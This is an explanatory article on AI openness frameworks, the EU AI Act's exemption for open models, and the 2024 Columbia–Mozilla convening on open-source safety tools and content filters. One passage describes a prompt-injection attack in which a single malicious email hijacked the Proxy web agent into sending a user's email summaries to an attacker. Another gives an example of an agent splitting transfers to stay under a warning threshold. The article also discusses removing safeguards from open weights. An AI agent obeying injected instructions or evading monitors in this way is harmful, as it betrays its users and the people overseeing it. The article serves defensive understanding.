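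Ai2 published the full training mix of Olmo 3, a capable model. This weakens the Open Source Initiative's concern that requiring open training data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. It does not settle the legal question, because much of the text comes from web pages that were never openly licensed. The OSI plans another version of its definition.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

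Openness can also reduce a developer's legal duties in the European Union. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, but it exempts developers of some open models from part of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), published two weeks earlier, explain who qualifies.

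A developer that qualifies need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it need not appoint a representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because, as the European Commission (2025) points out, an open licence reveals little about either subject. There are four conditions:

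- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. A limit to research or non-commercial use disqualifies it, and so does a clause that requires another licence above a certain number of users.
- The developer does not make money from access. Compulsory support contracts count as payment, as do advertisements on the only site that hosts the model. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless it serves only the model's security.
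- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.
- The model does not pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and with them systemic risk, above 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training.

The exemption is much easier to meet than the OSAID because it requires no training code and only a summary of the data. It also allows some safety restrictions, whereas the OSAID requires that use be permitted for any purpose. The Commission accepts licence terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate.

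The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The law firm DLA Piper lists the rules on general-purpose AI among the parts of the Act that remain in place.

### Verdicts on Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-120b

The table compares how each scheme classifies the two models from the previous section. Entries marked "applied" are unofficial ratings based on checking what the developers released against each scheme's criteria.

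| Scheme | Olmo 3 32B Think | gpt-oss-120b | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's gradient | Fully open | Downloadable | Applied |
| European Open Source AI Index | 4th of 123 entries (Olmo 3 family) | 61st of 123 | Published list, August 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 89 out of 100 (Olmo family) | 3 for the licence, 0 for pre-training data | Published marks |
| MOF | Probably Class I | Class III at most | Applied |
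| OSAID | Probably passes | Fails: no training code or full data description | Applied |
| EU exemption | Appears to qualify | Appears to qualify, if it poses no systemic risk | Applied |

The European Open Source AI Index does not number its entries. Its list appears to run from most to least open, because the last entry is Proton's assistant Lumo, which the index calls the least open it has ever added. The marks for gpt-oss-120b come from Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*, where 3 means that the licence has no meaningful limitations.

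Olmo 3 has the components for Class I of the MOF, but the MOF also requires open licences for the documentation. OpenAI's model could miss even Class III, which requires a data card, because OpenAI describes its training data only briefly. An earlier OLMo passed when volunteers tested the draft OSAID, though the OSI stresses that such results are not certifications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. With 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens, Olmo 3's pre-training took roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below the threshold for the EU exemption.

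All six schemes rate Olmo 3 higher or treat the two models alike, so this pair cannot show which scheme is best. The schemes disagree more about BLOOM. Solaiman calls it fully open, and its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ, is third in the European list. But its licence forbids some uses, so White and colleagues deny that it is open, and the OSI thinks it would probably pass only under different licence terms. A model with such a licence might qualify for the EU exemption if the restrictions were narrow enough. A Columbia-style inventory would accurately record the public components and the restrictive licence, but it would not settle whether a regulator should exempt the model.

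### Reception

*Exploring openness in AI*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), calls the framework paper "a welcome addition" to the OSI's own work on a definition and praises it for treating safeguards, licences and documentation as attributes. This is not an independent review, since the OSI's director co-wrote the framework paper.

Some later work on rating models started from schemes other than the Columbia framework. The European Open Source AI Index traces its approach to Liesenfeld, Dingemanse and Solaiman. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) give three examples of frameworks that assess openness less rigidly than the OSAID: the MOF, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's, and a scale by Eiras and colleagues. The Columbia framework is not among them, perhaps because it has no rating levels.

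Paris and colleagues also criticise the whole debate for borrowing too much from open source software. They searched 224,123 abstracts from many disciplines, identified 98 concepts of openness, such as open surgery and trade openness, and grouped them under interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a workshop, where participants thought the release of artifacts was too narrow a measure of openness. They thought people also need the skills to use what developers release and a say in the decisions.

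These objections are to openness frameworks in general, but they also apply to the Columbia framework. An appendix includes the question of how developers could build AI collaboratively and inclusively, yet the framework's stack has no place to record who took part.

Sarah Myers West, David Gray Widder and Meredith Whittaker made a more political objection in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that openness does little against concentrated power. The framework paper partly agrees, since it concedes the cost of chips, but it also suggests that openness could help competition even if people doubt its value for security. Paris and colleagues are closer to West, pointing out that publishing AI code does not spread the ability to build powerful models because few organisations have the resources.

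The European list offers some evidence for both views. At least 17 of its 123 entries are other developers' adaptations of Meta's Llama models. One individual, Bram Vanroy, has two entries, built on Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. Few individuals could train such models from scratch, so open weights allowed more people to develop them. But Vanroy and the Llama adapters all depend on base models from a few companies, which can decide not to release the weights of their next models.

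## The November 2024 meeting on openness and safety

The first convening left safety largely for later. The conclusion of *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* lists one task for future work, adding more information about safety mitigations. One of the paper's appendices also includes the question of how to deal with people who remove the guardrails from a model with public weights. Participants in the second convening, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, worked on the task but mostly set that question aside.

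### Preparation and scope

*IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) describes the meeting as an official event leading up to the AI Action Summit, which France would host in Paris in February 2025. François and Bdeir had organised the first convening, and Ludovic Péran is an AI product manager. The meeting took place on the eve of a gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. The French government co-sponsored the convening, and its AI minister gave the closing remarks.

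Before the meeting, twelve experts spent six weeks on a 40-page background document. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), the first summary of the results, names 51 attendees, including staff and the facilitator. The list was broader than in February and included people from Google DeepMind, Mistral, Nvidia, the US AI Safety Institute and the French government, but still no one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

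*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the full proceedings, appeared in June 2025. It begins with a practical problem for companies that download open models. They often have to find, combine and test their own safety filters, while a rented closed model usually comes with some.

The meeting focused on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little skill. It left out attacks by experienced adversaries and nearly everything a developer can do before or during a model's initial training. This scope suited the product builders the meeting was meant to help, but it excluded the cases that most worry critics of open weights.

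### The research agenda

The agenda's five topics are definitions of harm, public participation, agents, safety tools and content filters. François and colleagues do not rank the topics or say who should work on them.

Participants thought that companies and governments, when defining harm, pay too much attention to an AI system's users and too little to other people it affects. The proceedings compare this with car safety. A safety standard can cover only the driver, or it can also cover children in the back seat and pedestrians. A large car that appeals to buyers may endanger everyone else on the road. Participants therefore wanted developers to specify a use and an acceptable level of risk before calling anything safe. They also wanted records of every component, including data sources and human labour, and more attention to military AI. They left effects on jobs, the environment and public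 information for later research.

Participation is meant to catch failures that developers would miss. The proceedings list ten ways to involve outsiders, from labelling data to reporting incidents. A community could, for example, describe its customs in plain text for a developer to add to the model's standing instructions. François and colleagues acknowledge that such schemes could become unpaid labour. Paying people may not solve this, since research on blood donation suggests that payment can put volunteers off.

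The work on agents addresses harm that can't be detected from any single action. For example, a bank's agent might be able to check balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. Each ability looks harmless, but together they would let the agent send three payments of $9,999 at 3 a.m. instead of a $30,000 payment that would trigger a warning. The proposed remedy is a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and human approval for consequential actions.

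Such controls make an agent less convenient, and some developers skipped them. In March 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the participants, found that an attacker could use a single malicious email to take over Proxy, a web agent from the company Convergence, and make it send them summaries of the user's emails. The attack was a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads.

### The map of safety tools

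Developers had plenty of open safety tools by late 2024, but many duplicated each other or did not work together. Datasets used different labels for the same harms, so combining them meant paying people to relabel the examples. The participants sorted the tools by type of harm and by five stages of work: collecting data, tuning the model, filtering, evaluation and monitoring. The table lists some examples and the main gaps.

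| Harm | Examples of tools | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | PhotoDNA, which matches images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material | No open benchmark; matching misses new and AI-generated images; laws make data hard to share |
| Harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm | The Llama Guard filters; a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons | Filters mostly cover English text in chatbots; most tests use a single message |
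| Bias | Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of test sentences | No tools listed for tuning, filtering or monitoring |
| Privacy | Presidio, which finds and masks personal details | No benchmark for handling personal data; some datasets are for academics only |
| Attacks on the model's safeguards | Prompt Guard, which detects malicious prompts | Too few non-English datasets; most defences applied in training are still research projects |

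A developer can use the map to find a tool but not to judge whether it works. François and colleagues cite research showing that many tools in an OECD catalogue used faulty or discredited methods. They acknowledge that their map is only a start, and they report no tests of the tools in it.

### How a filter works and where it fails

A separate map compares 20 content filters by the harms they cover, their languages, size and licence, and which parts their developers released. The last comparison uses the first convening's approach to assess the safety tools. Developers had released training data for only four of the 20 filters. Thirteen worked only in English, one could check images, and two gave reasons for their decisions.

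Take a school that builds a homework chatbot on an open model and adds Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta.

1. A student sends a message. The system passes it to the filter before the main model sees it.
2. The filter compares the message with a list of harms, such as violent crime, privacy violations and self-harm, and returns a verdict.
3. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system sends a standard refusal. Otherwise the main model writes a reply.
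4. The filter checks the reply, and the system either shows it to the student or replaces it with a refusal.

Any filter will miss some harmful messages and block some harmless ones. Suppose students send 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false, and ten harmful messages still get through. With many filters, the school could raise the threshold for an alarm to reduce false alarms, but more harmful messages would get through.

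Some errors affect some groups more than others. Early versions of Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring comments, rated text as more toxic if it contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive training examples. Researchers later found that the tool also flagged German more readily than other languages. Even a correct flag can do harm if a student who writes about self-harm gets only a stock refusal.

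Filters also slow the system down and take up memory. The proceedings suggest that a developer can use a small filter for live conversations and a larger one to review the logs. It is harder to fix a filter that doesn't suit its use. Some filters were trained on isolated pieces of text but are used to check conversations, and many apply a fixed list of harms that may not match the school's own rules.

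The participants asked for a practical "cookbook" for developers, standard reports on performance, coverage of more languages and media, rules that developers can adjust, and explanations of why a filter blocked something. OpenAI released a model in October 2025 that meets the last two requests. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer gives the model a written policy and the content to check, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. But the model is slow and expensive to run on every message, and OpenAI found that filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

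None of this helps if the person running the model does not want a filter.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Mozilla and Columbia's open letter of October 2023 had called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. The proceedings explain why in more detail. Researchers can study an open model's inner workings, as they have with Gemma Scope, a set of tools for interpreting Google's Gemma models. They can also see the probabilities behind a model's output, which some safety measurements require and some closed services withhold. A company with its own copy of a model need not worry that a supplier's update will suddenly change how the model behaves. Communities can also adapt safeguards to their own languages and needs, which a distant developer might never do.

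The strongest objection to releasing model weights is still that a release is permanent, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and that users can remove the model's safeguards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers therefore have to assess both the model they release and the many altered versions that other people might make.

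François and colleagues reply that the debate has focused on malicious people and neglected careless deployment, casual misuse and honest mistakes, which account for many of today's most pressing risks. Hospitals, for instance, have used transcription software that invented parts of patients' records. This is a good reason to work on such failures, but it doesn't make deliberate misuse less dangerous.

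They also reply with a comparison to cybersecurity, quoting the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reports that security experts generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get such tools anyway. The comparison works better for filters and tests than for model weights. Attackers may learn something from an open filter, but defenders can use it immediately and improve it. If a model is more capable than anything already public, however, attackers might not have had an equivalent without its release.

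The objection would be weaker if safeguards built into a model's weights were hard to remove. The participants' map includes one project with this aim, Tampering Attack Resistance. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) called such techniques immature and noted that people had adapted many open models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. The 2026 risk management framework still lists resistance to tampering as a central unsolved problem.

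Some recent evidence favours openness. The November 2025 update describes closed-model developers adopting safety practices that others had developed on open models. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 also let outside researchers run safety studies on a model close to the frontier.

The safety of open models became more important as they grew more capable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Critics can take this to mean that dangerous abilities reach the public quickly. But it also means that a company that withholds its weights delays this only briefly if others publish theirs. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open models, because most of the capable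 ones are Chinese.

By then the disagreement was mostly about dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in July 2026 that his company had never called for a ban on open weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Two months later Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, contrasts Amodei's caution with the view of Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models. Both men have commercial reasons for their positions, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

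The San Francisco participants make a strong case for open safety tools and for open models whose likely failures are accidental. They say much less about whether a developer should release a model that could seriously help a skilled attacker, because they left such attackers out of the scope of their work.

### From San Francisco to Paris and ROOST

François and colleagues write that the agenda informed parts of the Paris summit, but they do not say which parts. The claim is plausible because France co-sponsored the meeting, though it comes from the organisers.

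The second convening had a more specific link to ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit organisation that builds free safety software. Mozilla's *ROOST* states that the convening helped to shape some of the organisation's priorities and created a community ready to work with it. ROOST launched at the summit with François as its founding president. According to Columbia SIPA (2025), the university's public policy school, it began at the Institute of Global Politics and had more than $28 million in initial funding. Mozilla traces ROOST to research at Columbia that it had supported with a small seed grant.

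Some participants in the convening took roles at ROOST. Juliet Shen became its head of product, and Chris DiBona became co-chair of its technical committee. In *Launching ROOST*, François thanks colleagues at Google DeepMind who had engaged with the work since the convening. OpenAI, which had sent nobody to the San Francisco meeting, became a founding partner.

ROOST has since worked on several of the gaps in the participants' maps. It helped OpenAI test and document gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* describes a December 2025 hackathon where outsiders tried the model with non-English policies. ROOST also keeps a public directory of open safety tools. The directory resembles the convening's map, although François (2025) does not connect the two in *ROOST in Review*.

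Child safety has been harder. In that review, François conceded that some of the most urgently needed open tools were still unavailable. In 2026 ROOST released Coop 1.0, free software that helps a platform's moderators review suspected child abuse material and report it to the US clearing house for such cases. One company with tens of millions of users estimates that running Coop in-house cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. But Coop relies on other tools to detect the material, so it does not fill the gap in detecting new and AI-generated images.

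*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws partly on the proceedings, by François and colleagues, for its classification of safeguards. It also covers tampering with model weights, which the convening largely left out.

Mozilla and Columbia do not appear to have held a third convening in 2025 or 2026, but ROOST runs regular public working-group meetings on Coop.
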